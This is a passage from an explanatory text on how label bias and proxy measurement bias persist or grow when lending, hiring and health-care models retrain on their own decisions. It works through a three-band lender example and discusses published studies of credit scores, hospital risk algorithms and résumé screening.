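A reversal can also mask label bias, which then becomes visible as the reversal fades. Suppose the bank has always recorded one in eight of B's repayments as a default, so that both groups start with an estimate of 70 per cent and the model seems to treat them equally. The bank splits its 300 loans evenly, and 90 of the 150 borrowers in each group repay. With the new records added, A's estimate is 66 per cent and B's is just under 60. The bank gives all later loans to A, whose estimate falls towards 60 per cent but never below it, so B never gets another loan. With a smaller share of wrong labels, B would keep getting loans for a few more rounds and then lose them in the same way.

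## How do the two biases part over many rounds?

In its first round, the three-band lender made the same decisions under label bias as under proxy measurement bias. It approved only B's top band and refused 100 of B's 180 creditworthy applicants. Suppose the lender continues for many rounds with the same 55 per cent cut-off. In each round, each true band in each group has 100 new applicants, and the lender adds the results of its loans to its old records.

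### Later rounds for the three-band lender

Start with label bias, and suppose the lender has fixed its record-keeping, so that every new label is right. The estimate for B's top band recovers quickly. It was 64 per cent in the old records, and after one round of 100 loans, 80 of which repay, it is 72 per cent. The estimate for B's middle band stays frozen at 48 per cent, as described earlier, unless the lender explores. If it makes $r$ exploratory loans in the middle band for every old record it holds there, the estimate becomes

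$$\frac{0.48 + 0.60\,r}{1 + r}$$

This passes 55 per cent once $r$ is above 1.4, so the lender needs more than 140 loans to outweigh 100 old records. At five loans a round that takes 29 rounds, or just over seven years if a round is a calendar quarter. Each of these loans earns 5 on average, but the lender expects to lose 7 based on its records, so it has no obvious reason to make them.

Exploration does not correct the lender's estimate if the new labels contain the old error. Of every 100 borrowers in the middle band given exploratory loans, 60 repay, but the lender records only 48 as repaying. Even after ten thousand such loans, it would still estimate the repayment rate at 48 per cent.

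Under proxy measurement bias, B's lowest recorded band contains people from both B's true bottom band and its true middle band. Exploratory loans go to both, so half the borrowers repay, and the lender concludes that it was right to refuse people in that recorded band. The labels are correct, so 50 per cent is an accurate repayment rate for the band as recorded.

| | Old labels wrong, new labels right | Old and new labels wrong | Scores too low, two bands merged |
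|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the refused band without exploration | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| Repayment rate recorded on exploratory loans | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Exploratory loans per old record needed to pass 55% | More than 1.4 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| True average profit on an exploratory loan | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| B's false negative rate once exploration ends | 22% | 56% | 56% |

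Exploration can correct the errors that some proxy biases cause. In the earlier version with a spare band at the bottom of the file, B's true middle band stays separate. A lender that judges B by A's rates expects 40 per cent of the people in that band to repay, but if it made exploratory loans, it would find that 60 per cent do.

Correcting only new records also affects the two biases differently. The lender still rejects B's middle band if new labels are correct, as above, but approves it immediately if new scores are correct, even in the version where two bands merged. New applicants from B's true middle band are then recorded in the middle band, where B's past repayment rate is 80 per cent because the people previously recorded there belonged in the top band. The lender approves the new applicants, 60 per cent of them repay, and its estimate falls gradually towards 60 per cent but stays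 above the cut-off. The lender has no records of B applicants in the top band, but it will approve them too if it expects higher bands to repay at least as well as lower ones. B's false negative rate falls from 56 to 22 per cent in one round.

All this assumes that the lender estimates each band separately, which few real models do. The lender could instead take A's repayment rates as given and subtract one average shortfall for B. The old, wrong labels put B 8, 12 and 16 points behind A in the three bands, an average of 12, so B's middle band again gets an estimate of 48 per cent. Correct new labels from B's top band then reduce the estimated shortfall in every band. After five rounds the shortfall is 4.5 points, the middle band's estimate is 55.5 per cent, and the lender approves that band without any exploration. A model that shares information between applicants can undo a freeze, though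 the same assumption does harm in a later example.

### Groups that never enter the data

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, use "censoring" to describe a model that refuses the same kind of applicant in every round and so never gets data on their outcomes. In their example, 70 per cent of a subgroup would repay, but 40 per cent of those repayments are recorded as defaults. The recorded repayment rate is therefore 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent cut-off, so the model refuses everyone in the subgroup.

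They then simulated 12 rounds of lending with correct new labels. The group made up 15 per cent of applicants, and the bank's starting file contained none of the group's repayers. In their main setting, a bank that only retrained its model approved nobody from the group in any round, while a bank with a representative starting file approved 58.6 per cent of the group. When the first bank also approved a random 1 per cent of the people it refused, the group's approval rate reached 14.6 per cent. This partial recovery would take longer for a smaller group. If the group is 1 per cent of all refusals, a bank that refuses 100 people a round and then approves a random 1 per cent of them needs 100 rounds, on average, to see one member's outcome.

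Bad luck in early hiring can have the same effect as bad records. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models unprejudiced firms with correct records that hire one worker at a time and share what they learn. The two groups have equal skills, but firms must learn separately how to read each group's CVs and references. If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, firms underrate the whole group, and a minority candidate then rarely looks like the best in the pool. Komiyama and Noda prove that firms eventually correct this error when the groups are equally large. When one group is larger, the expected loss from passing over better workers grows in proportion to the number of hires, so on average firms keep making these mistakes.

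This result means that a gap that stops changing is only weak evidence of label bias. A low estimate that nobody tests can come from wrong labels, unrepresentative data or a run of bad luck, and the lender's later records would look much the same in each case.

### When more data makes the lender surer of a wrong estimate

A lender might explore only while it is unsure. Lee and colleagues tested one such rule in their simulated bank, which explored when the 95 per cent confidence interval around an estimate included the cut-off. Under this rule, the three-band lender explores B's middle band, because its 100 records there give an estimate of 48 per cent with an interval from about 38 to 58, which includes the cut-off.

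If the new labels are right, the estimate climbs as the results come in, and the interval keeps including 55 per cent until the estimate itself passes it. If the new labels are wrong, the estimate stays where it is while the interval shrinks. After about 96 exploratory loans the top of the interval falls below 55 per cent, and the lender stops exploring, now confident in a figure that is 12 points too low. Under the proxy bias with merged bands, it stops after about 185 loans. (These numbers ignore chance variation in the results.)

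A confidence interval measures the error from having few records. It does not account for errors that every new record repeats, such as a biased label, or for information lost from the file, such as the difference between two merged bands. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty that more data can reduce from the "structural" uncertainty that a corrupted proxy causes.

More data can widen the true gap between groups while the recorded gap narrows. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) showed this in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, using the Adult census data. They treated recorded income as a biased stand-in for what people deserve to earn, and created "true" labels by changing women's negative labels to positive until the women's positive rate matched the men's. They trained a model on 10 people's recorded labels and then added up to 200 more, choosing whom to label partly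 to improve fairness. The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by the recorded labels, and this difference shrank as the data grew, but it was less accurate for women when judged by the true labels, and that difference increased. They found the same pattern in tweets that crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not, when they used the label for each tweet from the worker whose labels were most biased against African American English.

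The growth in that experiment probably has a limit. A model trained on 10 examples has learned very little, including about the bias in its labels, and it learns the bias as it gets better at predicting those labels. The census experiment stopped at 200 new labels because performance had levelled off by then. The three-band lender started with 300 records of B, which were enough to learn the bias fully, so its gap was at full size from the first round.

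### A simulated bank with five policies

Lee and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of the two biases over repeated rounds. They used the equations described earlier to generate 20,000 loan applicants and split them into quarters. The bank fits a logistic regression to the first quarter, for which it has every applicant's outcome. After that, it sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, and it uses them to update the same model each quarter.

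The bank's budget covers only 80 per cent as many loans as there are applicants who would repay, so even if it knew who they were, it would have to refuse a fifth of them. If the bank spends its whole budget, each extra loan to group B means one fewer for group A.

Each of the six bias settings has three levels, zero and two higher ones. Label bias lowers B's recorded score by 2 or 4 points, which is one or two standard deviations of the random variation in the true score. Proxy measurement bias lowers B's recorded salary by 1 or 2. Three historical bias settings lower B's actual salary, neighbourhood or score. The sixth setting is an "interaction" between salary and group, discussed below. Each bias seems to apply to the whole dataset, so the labels the bank collects in later quarters are as wrong as the early ones. This corresponds to the case in the three-band example where exploration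 returns 48 per cent again.

Lee and colleagues compared five policies:

| Policy | How the bank treats applicants it is unsure about |
|---|---|
| No exploration | Follows the model |
| Random exploration | Approves a random few |
| Probability-weighted exploration | Approves a few, favouring those the model thinks most likely to repay |
| Uncertainty-aware exploration | Approves a random few whose confidence intervals include the cut-off |
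| Counterfactual utility | Doesn't explore, but trains the model to count estimated results for refused people as well as actual results for borrowers |

They judged all five by the applicants' true outcomes. With no bias in the data, the policies performed similarly.

#### Results under label bias and proxy measurement bias

Under label bias, counterfactual utility moved the two groups' selection rates towards parity, while the other four policies ended up close to one another. Exploration did poorly, as the three-band example predicts, because exploratory loans produce labels with the same error. Under proxy measurement bias, counterfactual utility instead widened the gap in selection rates.

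| Gap between the groups in | Label bias | Proxy measurement bias |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Counterfactual utility moves towards parity | Counterfactual utility moves away from parity |
| False positive rate | Counterfactual utility reduces the gap | Probability-weighted exploration leaves the smallest gap |
| False negative rate | Unstable; can shrink and then overshoot | Unstable; can shrink and then overshoot |
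| Accuracy | Counterfactual utility brings the gap close to zero | Counterfactual utility ranks worst |

Lee and colleagues explain the reversal by where the policy gets its figures for refused people. The bank has no outcomes for them, so it uses the model's predictions, and under proxy measurement bias those predictions come from a salary that is too low for members of B. Valdrighi and colleagues describe the same device as an imputed label,

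$$\tilde{Y} = D\,Y + (1-D)\,\hat{Y}$$

where $D$ is 1 for an approved applicant and $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted outcome. The formula uses the real outcome where there is one, and whatever is wrong with the prediction everywhere else.

Corrupted predictions explain why counterfactual utility failed under proxy bias better than they explain why it succeeded under label bias. Under label bias, the predictions for refused members of B are just as corrupt, because the model learned them from wrong labels. In the three-band example, imputation would credit B's refused middle band with 48 repayers instead of 60. Under proxy bias, it would credit the lowest recorded band with 100 repayers out of 200, which is the correct total. If corrupted predictions were the only cause, counterfactual utility should have struggled with both biases. Something else must have helped B under label bias, and the policy's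 formula may explain what it was.

#### Two formulas that disagree about a refused repayer

Lee and colleagues define the bank's utility from one applicant as

$$u = d\,\big[\,y\,g - (1-y)\,l\,\big] + (1-d)\,\big[\,(1-y)\,g - y\,l\,\big]$$

where $d$ is 1 if the bank lends, $y$ is 1 if the person would repay, $g$ is the gain on a good loan and $l$ the loss on a bad one. The second half covers refusals. Refusing someone who would have defaulted counts as a gain of $g$, and refusing someone who would have repaid counts as a loss of $l$.

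The objective they give for training the model is different:

$$\sum_t \Big( D_t\big[\,Y_t\,g - (1-Y_t)\,l\,\big] + (1-D_t)\big[\,p_t\,g - (1-p_t)\,l\,\big] \Big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted chance of repayment and $D_t$ is a smoothed decision, close to 1 for people well above the threshold and close to 0 for people well below it. If a repaid loan earns 40 and a default loses 100, refusing an applicant who is certain to repay counts as −100 under the first formula and +40 under the second.

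The formulas lead to different lending decisions. Under the utility definition, lending is better than refusing whenever the chance of repayment is above one half, whatever $g$ and $l$ are. An ordinary bank with these gains and losses would require a 71 per cent chance. Under the training objective, lending and refusing are worth the same on average if $p_t$ is accurate, so the bank has no reason under this objective to prefer good borrowers.

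It does reward the model for making high predictions about the people it refuses. Their half of the objective rises with $p_t$, and the bank has no outcomes for them that could contradict a high prediction. Under label bias the model refuses B more often than A, so raising the predictions for refused people would tend to shift a fixed budget of loans towards B. This may be why the policy moved towards parity despite its wrong labels. If so, it helped B as a side effect of the formula, not by detecting any label bias. The published formulas do not show which version the simulation used, so this explanation needs to be checked against the code.

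The results under historical bias fit this suspicion. Counterfactual utility also ranked well when B's true scores were lower, although in that setting the labels were right and B's members did repay less often. Recording error and a real disadvantage give the bank much the same labels, as the equations for the record showed and *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) also notes. The bank therefore ranks its applicants in much the same way in both settings, but Lee and colleagues judge it against different true outcomes. Counterfactual utility brought the accuracy gap close to zero under recording error, while the policy with no exploration kept the smallest accuracy gap under a real disadvantage. A bank choosing between these two policies would need to know why B's recorded repayment rate is low, which it can't learn from any of the five policies.

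#### The interaction setting

Every policy left a substantial gap between the groups in one setting, which Lee and colleagues call "interaction proxy bias" and treat as a corrupted proxy. But in *BiasOnDemand*, the software that generates the data, Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues define it as a historical bias that lowers the outcome for members of B with high salaries. The file contains no errors, and high earners in B really do repay less often than high earners in A, perhaps because they have less family wealth to fall back on.

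Part of the lasting gap in selection rates may therefore reflect a real difference in repayment. Another part probably comes from the model, a logistic regression with one coefficient for salary and one for group. This model assumes that salary relates to repayment in the same way in both groups, which isn't true here.

Suppose that in the three-band example B's true repayment rates are 40, 60 and 50 per cent, so that only its top band differs from A's. The lender again subtracts B's average shortfall from every band, which helped B's middle band earlier. The average is now 10 points, so the lender estimates B's rates at 30, 50 and 70 per cent. It refuses the middle band, whose true rate is above the cut-off, and lends to the top band, whose true rate is below it. All its new records of B come from the top band, where the shortfall is 30 points, so the average shortfall rises every round.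 After nine rounds it reaches 25 points, the top band's estimate drops to the cut-off, and B gets no more loans. The selection-rate gap has grown from 33 to 67 points, even though all the records are correct.

Random exploration would not solve this quickly, because the lender would keep averaging the new results into a single shortfall. The lender would have to let the shortfall vary by band.

#### Why the false negative gap is unstable

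The gap in false negative rates changed direction more than any other gap. Policies that approved more of the minority could reduce it at first, then overshoot in later quarters. In the interaction setting, the policies' results diverged. No policy avoided large gaps in every setting, and counterfactual utility had the widest spread of results.

The loan budget may be partly responsible. Suppose each group has 500 people who would repay. The bank can make 800 loans, and if they all go to people who would repay, it refuses 200 of the 1,000. The groups' false negative rates could be 20 and 20 per cent, 10 and 30, or 0 and 40. The bank makes the same profit in each case, so it has no financial reason to prefer one, and a small change in how the model ranks people near the threshold can change the gap a lot. The false positive rate in this example is zero for both groups, because no loans are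 left for people who would default. The actual simulation is less simple, but Lee and colleagues report that gaps in false positive rates were small in their main experiment.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

Lee and colleagues give conflicting evidence on profit. In their main text, they report that counterfactual utility earned the bank better profits than the other policies as label bias increased, and they conclude that fairer outcomes came at little or no cost. In their appendix, counterfactual utility is consistently the least profitable policy, including when label bias is the only bias, and probability-weighted exploration is the most profitable in nearly every setting. The differences are modest either way, since all the final profits in the main text lie between 6 and 7 on its scale. Probability-weighted exploration plausibly does well because it gives its exploratory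 loans to the applicants most likely to repay. The claim that fairness costs nothing is unproven for counterfactual utility.

Several details of the set-up are inconsistent too. The main text describes ten quarters, but the list of settings gives eight rounds. The listed settings give 32,805 combinations, but the stated total is 10,935, which is the number for five biases instead of six. The appendix's rankings also omit historical bias in salary, so perhaps that bias was never varied.

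The mismatch between the group codes in the main text and the equations matters more. The documentation for *BiasOnDemand* matches the equations, which, taken literally, mean the biases would hurt the majority. The mismatch affects any statement about which group a policy helped, but not whether a gap moves towards zero or away from it, so the central contrast between the two biases still holds.

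The proxy setting also changes two things at once. The model sees the true salary when the proxy bias is zero, but at any higher setting Baumann and colleagues' software replaces the salary with the proxy, which in the equations has random noise for everyone as well as a shift for B. A model that knows each person's group could learn to correct a constant shift, as the single-round experiments showed, but it can't remove noise. Some of the trouble that Lee and colleagues attribute to biased measurement could therefore come from noise that affects both groups. Running the simulation with the noise and no shift would show how much.

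The software generates all the simulated applicants before the first decision, so a refusal in one quarter doesn't lower anyone's credit score or discourage anyone from applying or training. Of the five feedback loops described earlier, only the model loop operates. The bank also uses only one kind of model. Lee and colleagues present the policies as illustrations of a mechanism, not as methods ready for a real lender. I expect the direction of the main result to depend at least as much on the training formula as on the bias, but nobody has yet separated their effects.

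### When a gap grows and when it only persists

A refusal creates no label, so refusing members of B cannot add to the label bias in the lender's records unless the lender assigns the missing labels itself. The old errors remain in the records, and the three-band lender's selection-rate gap is 33 points in both the first round and the hundredth.

Features behave differently because people's files keep changing whether or not they get a loan. A refusal can create new proxy measurement bias, as in the earlier example of two equally reliable applicants, so this bias can grow through refusals alone. Chien and colleagues estimate that about 26 million people in the United States cannot get credit because they have no history, and cannot build a history without credit.

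Label bias starts to grow once the lender treats refusals as failures, as in the medical loop described earlier. If the three-band lender records its 100 refused applicants from B's middle band as defaulters, the band's estimated repayment rate falls from 48 to 24 per cent in one round. If the lender instead used the model's own predictions for those applicants, the estimate would stay at 48 per cent, and the gap would persist without growing.

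Research on language models trained on generated text shows a similar difference between copying an error and adding to it. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which biased synthetic examples made up half the training data in every round. The model's salary predictions rose for men and fell for women from round to round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated training on a model's own output usually did not strengthen a trait. The trait did grow when each cycle rewarded the model for showing more of it and continued from the previous cycle's model, but not when every cycle restarted from the original model. Language models differ from a lender's scoring model, so these results support the general mechanism more than any forecast about loans.

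A gap can also grow or shrink because the people change. It grows, for example, when badly served applicants leave the pool or stop investing in skills. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a simplified model in which selecting people alters the population that applies later. It shows that simple policies of investing in people can eliminate long-run disparities with little loss to the decision maker. For the three-band lender, though, such a policy would change B's true repayment rates without correcting the recording error. If B's middle band improved from 60 to 68 per cent, a lender that still missed a fifth of its repayments would record 54 per cent and keep refusing that band.

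## What do records from lending, hiring and health care show?

The three-band lender's mistakes are easy to count because the example gives everyone's true outcome. Real records don't include this, so researchers have to look for it in a second measurement of the same people, such as a diagnosis or repayment on a car loan. Three large studies do this. The health care study finds label bias, the lending study finds proxy measurement bias, and the hiring study deals with selective labels. None of them tracks a working model as it retrains on its own decisions, so their evidence about later rounds comes from argument or simulation.

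### Health care: recording cost in place of illness

The clearest measured case of label bias comes from American hospitals. Many health systems give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated nurse, and use commercial models to decide who needs this help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such model's scores for 43,539 white patients (group A) and 6,079 Black patients (group B) at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). Patients above the 97th percentile of the score entered the programme automatically, and the hospital referred the others above the 55th to their own doctors for a decision.

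The model predicts what a patient will cost, and the hospital treats that as a measure of how much care the patient needs. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' medical records. At the 97th percentile, members of B had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and members of A had 3.8, so B's patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked it only against its cost label would have found little wrong.

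| Average per patient per year | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Spending | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Days in hospital | 0.50 | 0.78 |

B has 58 per cent more chronic conditions than A but only 12 per cent higher average spending, so spending per condition is roughly $4,400 for B and $6,300 for A. The raw labels seem to favour B because they don't adjust for the number of conditions. Dividing spending by conditions is crude, since the two groups may have different illnesses, but the resulting gap is in the same direction as the one found at equal scores.

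Selection rates are misleading in the same way. B made up 12 per cent of the patients and 17.7 per cent of those who got extra help, so B already had the higher selection rate. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity would raise B's share of the help to 46.5 per cent. A rule that equalised selection rates would have cut that share to about 12 per cent. Historical bias and label bias are both present here, because B's patients are sicker and the label captures only part of the difference.

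The true disparity may be even larger, because a chronic condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it. A group with less access to care probably has more undiagnosed illness, as in the undertesting that Chang and colleagues describe.

The model's maker confirmed the finding on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The maker and the researchers then built a version whose label combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions. This reduced bias by 86 per cent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth, or by 84 per cent, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Changing the label removed most of the disparity, which suggests that the label was the main fault. Neither figure measures what happened to patients once hospitals used the rebuilt model.

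Later work covers both the labels and the inputs of predictive models. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* examines how much data a hospital needs to choose a better label. Its method compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and could identify the least biased from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* studies how the choice of risk factors matters when a model predicts spending for the same kind of programme. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written for models that predict hospital readmission, includes an item on whether the predicted outcome is a fair stand-in for patients' needs.

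Health records contain proxy measurement bias too. The same checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped predict strokes. None of these is relevant to strokes, but they identify patients who use a lot of health care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has few such entries, whatever her risk. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* gives a more direct example, a kidney function formula with an adjustment that implied Black patients had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white patients. The adjustment could keep Black patients from getting a transplant. In 2020 the US Congress asked the federal health research agency to review algorithms that use race or ethnicity.

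The hospital recalculated its scores from the previous year's insurance claims, so one year's decision could affect the next year's score. A patient who isn't selected may keep getting too little care, cost little and score low again. But these programmes also aim to reduce costs, so a patient who is selected could score lower afterwards too. Obermeyer and colleagues reported how sick people were at a given score, which isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

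### Lending: noisier scores for people with thin files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the credit score, an input to lending decisions. They combined credit files for 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017 with property records and marketing data to measure how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. They ran the analysis twice, once with racial and ethnic minorities as group B and once with the quarter of applicants who had the lowest incomes.

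Mortgage default can be observed only for people who got a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at applicants' other debts. They counted an applicant as having defaulted if the person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying, whether or not the person got the mortgage. More than 90 per cent of applicants had at least one other loan, and among approved applicants this measure correlated closely with mortgage default.

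Repayment on other loans is a sensible but imperfect substitute. A car loan shows how a rejected applicant pays her debts without a mortgage, but a mortgage might have made those payments harder. The data also exclude the few applicants with no other loans, who presumably have some of the thinnest credit files. Blattner and Nelson also had to infer minority status from names and addresses, and mistakes in doing so would probably make a real difference between groups harder to see.

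The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9 per cent lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes.

This is proxy measurement bias in the form of noise. It is not evidence of a constant shift, because lowering every score in B by 20 points would leave the ranking within B, and so its AUC, unchanged. There could also be a shift. Earlier research found that borrowers with the same credit score default at different rates in different groups. A shift could cause this, but Blattner and Nelson show by simulation that noise alone can also cause it if the groups' true default risks differ.

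#### Why the noise is hard to remove

In the single-round examples, a lender that knew who was in which group could sometimes correct a faulty feature. Blattner and Nelson tried the equivalent with real credit files. They trained models to predict default on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from each file, and then trained separate models for each group. They also reweighted the data so that both groups counted equally. Neither change had much effect on the gap in accuracy, whether they used logistic regression or more flexible methods, because the problem is in the files themselves.

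B's files contain less information. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The score also worked less well for people with a serious past default (0.72) than for those with a clean record (0.82), and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have such a default. Together, differences in the number of accounts, the length and variety of borrowing and past defaults accounted for 46 to 53 per cent of the gap in AUC, depending on the version of B.

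Most of the remaining gap was among people with clean files, whose first default is harder to predict if they belong to B. Blattner and Nelson thought the files might be missing defaults on payday loans, which traditional credit bureaus often don't record, but adding those loans made no difference. They also suggest that B's incomes are more volatile, in which case even a complete file would predict default less accurately.

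#### What better scores would change

To find out what the noise costs, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender that combines the credit score with everything else it knows. A version with only the score shows how it works. The lender's estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is

$$\frac{h\,s + h_0\,\mu}{h + h_0}$$

where $s$ is the score, $\mu$ is the average in the applicant's group, $h$ is one divided by the variance of the noise, and $h_0$ is one divided by the variance of true creditworthiness. The noisier the score, the closer the estimate stays to the group's average.

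Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Suppose it is 0.5 for group A and 1.1 for group B, and that creditworthiness in both groups has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An applicant with a score of 1 has an estimated creditworthiness of 0.80 if she belongs to A and 0.45 if she belongs to B. If the cut-off is 0.5, only the applicant from A gets a loan. The lender approves 29 per cent of A and 23 per cent of B, although the groups are equally creditworthy.

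Real groups differ in more than noise, so Blattner and Nelson fitted their model to data on approvals, scores and defaults. To estimate how often applicants right at the cut-off default, they used the fact that American banks lend more in poorer areas shortly before regulators examine them on such lending. For example, if a bank makes ten extra loans before an examination and sees three extra defaults, the default rate at the cut-off is 30 per cent. The actual rates were 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others. Because these rates are so close, they found no sign that lenders deliberately held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

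In the fitted model, lenders approve about 35 per cent of minority applicants and over half of other applicants. Making minority applicants' scores as precise as those of other applicants would raise their approval rate by 8 percentage points and close about half of the gap. Nearly half of that gain comes from lenders refusing fewer people who deserved a loan. For low-income applicants, the same improvement raises approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also identify people who were getting loans they shouldn't have had. The abstract's claim that better scores could halve the disparities is therefore right for minority applicants but not for low-income applicants. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the effect of the bank examinations on lending to that group was less clear.

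In a result relevant to automation, Blattner and Nelson found that the gaps between groups in wrongful refusals grew when they removed everything except the credit score from the model. The lender's other information, which can include impressions from dealing with the applicant, was helping group B.

#### Do refusals keep files thin?

Blattner and Nelson argue that unequal access to credit now leads to unequal credit records later. A refused applicant adds no mortgage to her file, so her score stays noisy and the next lender is also more likely to refuse her. They call this "credit score hysteresis". It resembles the trap in Baek and Makhdoumi's hiring model, where a firm that hires few people from a group gets worse at judging later applicants from that group.

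They propose this loop but do not measure it. They compare people with few accounts to people with many, who differ in other ways too, so the AUCs of 0.72 and 0.85 don't show how much more accurate one extra loan would make a particular person's score. Their estimate of the effect of better scores also covers only a single round, with the same applicants and underlying risks.

Chien and colleagues' figure of about 26 million Americans with no credit history matches an estimate for 2010 that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, published in 2015. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, have since cut that estimate to 13.5 million because the original data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

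| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A credit score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction only slightly lowers the share of adults who had no credit score in 2010, from 19.3 to 18.5 per cent. It mostly reclassifies people from having no file to having one that is too old or too thin to score. Such a file may include an unpaid debt but none of the debts the person repaid, which could be worse for an applicant than having no file.

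By 2020 the share without a score had fallen to 12.5 per cent, or about 32 million adults. The overall number fell despite any effect of refusals on credit files. But Kambara and Luce compare the population at two dates rather than following the same people, and they do not break the figures down by group, so B's share of the people without scores could have risen or fallen.

### Hiring: models that learn only from past interviews

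Li and colleagues' study of résumé screening comes closest to repeated rounds of selection. It covers 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés, so it never found out whether those applicants would have done well at interview. Black and Hispanic applicants (group B) sent in 13 per cent of the applications and got under 5 per cent of the jobs.

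Li and colleagues trained a model on the interviews held before 2018 to predict whether an applicant would end up being hired if the company interviewed them. They then worked through the 39,947 later applications in rounds of 100. A conventional model picked the applicants with the highest predictions. An exploring model started from the same predictions but ranked people by

$$\hat{p}(x) + 1.96\,u(x)$$

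where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the predicted chance of being hired and $u(x)$ is a bonus that is larger for people whose features are rare in the data so far. If one applicant has a prediction of 12 per cent and a bonus term of 0.01, and another has 10 per cent and 0.03, the conventional model prefers the first. The exploring model gives them 0.14 and 0.16 and prefers the second. Both models could see race and gender, and after each round both added new results to their data.

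| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| B's selection rate | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| A's selection rate | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviews that lead to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

(The selection rates are approximate and follow from the shares of interviews and applications.)

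The exploring model more than doubles B's share of interviews. Both models seem to pick much better candidates than the recruiters did. When Li and colleagues trained the models to predict job *offers*, B's share of interviews under the conventional model fell even lower, to below 2 per cent.

The hire rates for the two models are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues calculate them by giving more weight to interviews that recruiters were unlikely to grant, similar to the correction in the urn model of police patrols. This works only if the recruiters had no useful information beyond the data. The comparison of strict and lenient screeners supports this assumption.

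A second check does not use the weighting. Some applicants got an interview only because they were randomly assigned to a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline cases, the half that the exploring model scored higher had a hire rate of about 8.5 per cent, against 6.3 per cent for the other half, and B's share was also larger (9.8 against 6.9 per cent). The conventional model's high scorers did as well as the exploring model's, but only 4.5 per cent of them belonged to B, compared with 13.9 per cent of its low scorers. Interviewing more of the people the conventional model favoured would therefore have raised the hire rate but further reduced B's share of interviews.

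#### What the replayed rounds can and cannot show

The rounds in this study replay old records. When a model chose someone, Li and colleagues could add a result to its data only if a recruiter had also interviewed that person. The models therefore learned much more slowly than they would have in live use, and neither showed signs of learning over the 16 months. B's low share under the conventional model seems to come from that model's initial data, and the replay gives no evidence that a feedback loop lowered it further. The exploring model's preference for B didn't fade either, which is mildly encouraging because poor new results for B would have weakened it.

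Li and colleagues also ran simulations with altered data. In one, Black applicants improved steadily through 2018 until all of them would have earned a job. The exploring model learned this quickly and soon chose almost nobody else. The conventional model eventually did the same, but much later, because it selected so few Black applicants for interviews. This result is less severe than the three-band lender's freeze, probably partly because the improvement was so extreme. A model that selects only a handful of people from group B for interviews will eventually detect an improvement if all of them succeed, but it could take far longer to detect a modest one. When applicants from a group got worse instead, the exploring model sharply reduced how many of them it selected for interviews.

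Neither model could have detected label bias, because the label is the company's own hiring decision and new labels would repeat any error in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as improvements by the company's own standards. They also looked for evidence from the job itself, but only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings, and those ratings are also opinions, given by managers. Among these 296, the people whom recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating. Higher scores from the models tended to go with better ratings or more promotions, though the relationship was often unclear.

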